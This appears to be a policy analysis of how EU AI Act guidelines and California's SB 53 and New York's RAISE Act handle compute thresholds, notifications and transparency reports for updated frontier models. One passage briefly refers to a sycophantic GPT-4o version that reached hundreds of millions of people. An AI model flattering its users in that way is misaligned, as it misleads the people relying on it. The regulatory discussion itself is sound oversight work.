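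Google's policy for checking new versions uses almost the same standard and has the same weakness, since the developer has to judge in advance whether a change is material. The six-month report is a backstop, but like Anthropic's schedule, it can miss short-lived updates.

Developers that don't sign the Code have to explain how they comply by other means. The Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about modifications made during a model's lifecycle, so the AI Office may ask them more detailed questions about updates than it asks signatories.

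None of this reaches the public directly. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies send notifications, model reports and incident reports through a secure system called EU SEND. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The only document every provider must publish is a summary of the content used for training, which covers data rather than compute.

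### The older models have until August 2027

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every update in the case studies of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro came before August 2025, so none could have triggered an EU notification at the time, however much compute it used.

Some may never trigger one, since the last general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots are due to leave the API more than six months before the deadline.

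The lifecycle rule also gives newer versions of older models the extra time. The European Commission writes that the 2027 date covers older models throughout their lifecycle. If a developer released a model in early 2025 and post-trained the same base model into a new product in 2026, the product would count as the older model and have the later deadline, even under a new name. That gives developers a reason to reuse old base models, or at least to tell the Commission that they have. Outsiders often can't tell which deadline applies to a 2026 release, because developers rarely disclose which base model a product uses.

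### No revision in 2026, and a disputed threshold

The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the guidelines in 2026. In May, its publication page still listed only the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's 30 July update, gives two dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. But it describes the 2025 rules, including the 10^23 threshold, so the firm probably mistook a web page update for a new document and got a year wrong. The AI Office did add a list of answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the list covers compute thresholds and models modified by another company, among other topics.

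The 10^25 threshold is the more contested issue. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflects 2023 technology and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number without a new law, through a delegated act.

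The age of the 10^25 FLOP threshold matters because the Act targets the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't define "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. As the frontier moves, more models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. Their developers must then notify the Commission and persuade it to excuse them, which creates work for both.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, many current models would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that per training run. But several of those models might be close to the new threshold, so further training could determine whether their developers have to notify the Commission. When frontier models pass the threshold during pretraining, the Commission learns about them early and hears nothing about their updates.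 If they approached it only after release, the Commission would learn about them late, and the disputes over rejected candidates, repeated post-training and recital 111 would start to affect major models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to formally demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, have a model recalled and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can fine it and designate its model as one with systemic risk.

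The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their safety duties.

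Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes what the Commission asked, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the companies or mention training compute. The Commission may have asked about compute anyway, or may already have had the figures from notifications.

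Virkkunen also said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. This matches the AI Office's stated preference for holding technical discussions with companies and using its formal powers when those fail. If the Office asks about an update's compute in such a discussion, the question may leave no public record.

At a press briefing on 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds, citing the German news site heise, that the Commission would not comment even on which model versions are available in the EU.

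Its capacity is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A team of that size is unlikely to reconstruct the compute of individual updates unless something else draws its attention to a model.

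Customers could provide that prompt. Companies that build on a model can submit a formal complaint that its provider has broken the rules. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these companies and a tool for whistleblowers. A developer whose software suddenly ran on different weights, as happened with Gemini in May 2025, could complain if the provider had not updated its documentation to match. The developer could not complain about a missing compute figure, because providers don't have to give customers one.

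## US rules: California, New York and the revoked federal order

The EU treats an updated model as the same model, so a developer usually notifies the Commission only once. California and New York require developers to publish a report for some updates, but neither state requires the report to include a compute figure.

### Which models the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, as copied in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

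New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. The original version required developers to write safety protocols and give them to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced it with a close copy of California's law. The original had no equivalent of the transparency report that developers must now publish, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold.

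Both laws clearly count training after release, which the EU's recital 111 leaves open to argument. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. An update can therefore turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. Suppose a model took 9.8 × 10^25 operations by its launch and an update adds 3 × 10^24. The total is now 1.01 × 10^26, and the updated version is the first that the law covers. The most natural reading is that this version is a new frontier model, which requires a report however slight the change. A model already over the threshold could get a much larger update without a report if its developer didn't consider the change substantial.

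The state laws give much less detail than the EU guidelines on how to count compute. They don't mention synthetic data, discarded samples, failed experiments or a margin of error. They also don't cover developers that return to the base model for each update. But their definition is based on the compute used to train a given model, which suggests counting only the training behind one set of weights. If every figure in the earlier example of a launch version and five updates is multiplied by ten, each version took 9.4 × 10^25 operations. Probably none of them is a frontier model, although the developer used 1.14 × 10^26 operations on all six.

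Outsiders disagree about which models exceed the 10^26 threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets it and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models that meet it. Brookings greatly overstates the gap, since tens of models were expected to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, only one order of magnitude lower, within months of April 2026. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered. The law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26, so this count is consistent with Brookings' first claim only if those companies had already started such runs.

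Most Claude models released in 2026 may be outside both laws, going by Sam McCandlish's remark about their training runs. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Neither law requires developers to publish a list of their frontier models, so the public can't look up which models are covered.

### What the report must contain

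California and New York both require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also include summaries of their work on catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

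| Every frontier developer must publish | Large frontier developers must also summarise |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| A way for people to contact the developer | The results of those assessments |
| The model's release date | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| The languages it supports | Other steps taken under the developer's own safety framework |
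| The kinds of output it supports | |
| Its intended uses | |
| General restrictions or conditions on its use | |

The laws use a compute figure to decide which developers have to publish, but they do not require those developers to disclose one. They also do not require disclosure of the model's size, its knowledge cut-off, the type of training or the version from which an update started.

A system card or model card that contains the listed items satisfies the law. Anthropic's addendum for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have supplied most of what a large developer must now disclose, even without a compute figure.

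Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is useful for risk assessments but not for training compute. Developers don't have to publish the compute figure, so they can leave it out without telling readers that it is missing.

### The developer sets the test for a "substantial" change

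Neither law defines "substantially modified". Both require each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" this, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A frontier developer with lower revenue must also report on substantially modified models but doesn't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn how it decides which models qualify.

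The choice of test matters a great deal. The table shows the results of four possible tests on two updates from earlier sections. These results are only an illustration, because both updates came before the laws and neither model is known to have passed 10^26.

| Possible test for a substantial modification | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training took over a third of the original compute | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
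| Effective compute rose fourfold | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Severe risks changed materially | Probably not | Arguable, since dangerous capabilities rose in every area tested |
| Functionality or performance changed materially | Yes | Yes |

Since both laws are about catastrophic risk, a developer could reasonably choose the risk-based test. Under that test, OpenAI probably would not have had to file a report on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, although that version affected hundreds of millions of people.

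The framework binds the developer once it is public. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. But outsiders can check only some kinds of test. If a developer promised in its framework to publish a new report whenever a model gained five points on a named benchmark, anyone could run the benchmark, but outsiders could not check a promise to publish one whenever effective compute doubled. A developer can also change the test, though it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

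Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Its announcement lists the risks the compliance framework covers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but doesn't give the test for a substantial modification. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and "clear decision authority". Without a numerical threshold for a substantial modification, the developer decides case by case, as it does under the voluntary policies.

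### When another company modifies the model

The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

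The rules are less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a company releases a model with public weights that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the threshold, but it seems that nobody owes a report on the finished model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and neither company used enough on this model. The second company might still be a frontier developer, because the compute rule counts the original run as well as later training applied to "a preceding foundation model". The EU has a one-third test for such modifications, but this one is too small to meet it.

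### California's training-data law has a definition

California had already defined a similar phrase in Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a training data law enacted in September 2024. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". This covers far more than a risk-based test would. An "other update" doesn't have to involve training, so the definition might even include a new system prompt that materially changed a chatbot's functionality or performance.

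AB 2013 also treats a company that substantially modifies a system as a developer, regardless of how much compute it uses. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) notes that this includes a company that retrains or fine-tunes a third party's model.

A court might look to this definition for guidance in interpreting SB 53, but AB 2013 limits its definitions to its own part of the Civil Code. SB 53 also requires each large developer to explain how it decides what is substantial, which would be pointless if the legislature had meant to import a fixed definition. Developers usually announce an update because it changes performance, so applying the AB 2013 definition to SB 53 would make nearly every announced update to a frontier model reportable. Reporting the seven basic items each time would be easy enough, but producing a new set of risk assessments would be harder.

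AB 2013 is more useful than SB 53 for finding out about an update's training, although it doesn't require compute either. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data, and they have to do so again before each substantial modification becomes publicly available in California. Three of the twelve listed items bear directly on the problems that outsiders had in the earlier cases:

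- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the period over which the developer collected the data
- the dates when the developer first used each dataset in development

The collection period works like a legally required knowledge cut-off. A dataset first used after a model's launch would be good evidence that an update involved new training data. The number of data points is closest to D, the token count in the compute formula, but a data point could be a word, a web page or a whole conversation. A range such as "trillions" would leave the same tenfold uncertainty as OpenAI's gpt-oss card. The count also doesn't show how many times the model trained on each item.

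The practical value of AB 2013 depends on how much developers choose to write. Conventus Law points out that the statute doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires and has no compliance mechanism. A developer could post one summary that combines the data for a whole model family, update it with each release, and reveal little about any single update.

### Three updates from 2026

OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 10 February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model's name and its API alias, gpt-5.2-chat-latest, stayed the same. *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a more measured tone and answers that put the most important information first. Altman called the update "not a huge change".

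As usual, OpenAI's release note gave no compute figure. It also lacked the risk summaries that a large developer's report must contain, so it couldn't count as a transparency report. OpenAI may not have needed to publish one. A release note was enough if OpenAI judged the update insubstantial under its own framework, or if GPT-5.2 Instant was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI could also cite Altman's remark to argue that the change wasn't material under the broader wording of AB 2013.

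Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which kept its name, is a harder case. Jetstream's *Major Upgrade! Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026) reports that Google announced the upgrade on 12 February for AI Ultra subscribers, with much stronger reasoning in science, research and engineering. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week, and Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation.

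In its index of model cards, Google DeepMind dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, so Google did not revise that card to cover the Deep Think upgrade. It dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card 19 February, a week after the upgrade. If the upgraded Deep Think already ran on the weights that became Gemini 3.1 Pro, subscribers used those weights for a week before Google published the card for them. Google writes in the 3.1 card that it may update cards as a model is improved or revised, but it does not commit to doing so.

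This doesn't show that Google broke the law. SB 53 would have required a report by 12 February only if the model's training had passed 10^26 operations and the upgrade was substantial under Google's own test. Google could also have published the required items somewhere other than a model card. The phrase "technical foundation" comes from a journalist and could mean shared methods rather than shared weights. Still, Google's upgrade is much harder to dismiss as insubstantial than OpenAI's, because Google advertised it as major.

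DeepSeek's note on the 0731 version of V4-Flash revealed the most about training. DeepSeek attributed the change to new post-training but didn't give the amount. V4-Flash very probably took less than 10^26 operations, so the law didn't require a report, and nothing on the transparency report's list covers an explanation like DeepSeek's.

### Can anyone check compliance?

When a developer updates a model without publishing a report, the model may be below the threshold, the developer may consider the change insubstantial, or the developer may have broken the law. An outsider usually can't tell which. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. This objection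 is strong for same-name updates, since there may be no visible reason for suspicion.

California has a process that could improve this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Outsiders can't verify training compute well, because even Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by a factor of three. But the department does not have to review the term "substantially modified", and any change would need a new law. The September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

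New York's regulator has more discretion. The amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples concern safety incidents and copies of the frameworks, not compute, but the list is open-ended. So the office could require developers to report the compute of each update, or to explain why they judged an update insubstantial, without a new statute. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

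Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner after a material change. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a change of owner requires a new filing but an update to a model's weights doesn't.

### Federal reporting and its end

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, and the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Regular reports have an advantage over the state laws for tracking updates, because a developer doesn't first have to decide whether a change is substantial.

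On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the law firm Alston & Bird says directs federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. That left the states to act, but according to IAPP, Trump issued another order shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, aiming to curb state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding.

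Some proposals for a national law would carry over the state approach to updates. Anthropic has proposed a federal framework that would require developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model and update the card if they "substantially modified" the model. The proposal doesn't define the phrase or mention compute reports. It would prohibit developers from lying about whether they had followed their own frameworks, which gives some protection against false accounts of updates, but only where those frameworks cover updates.

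A national law could also face the disagreements that already divide the EU and the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope, and warns that such details have held up legislation before. The rules on updates differ widely. Doubling a frontier model's training compute after release wouldn't require a new EU notification, but it could require a public report in California.
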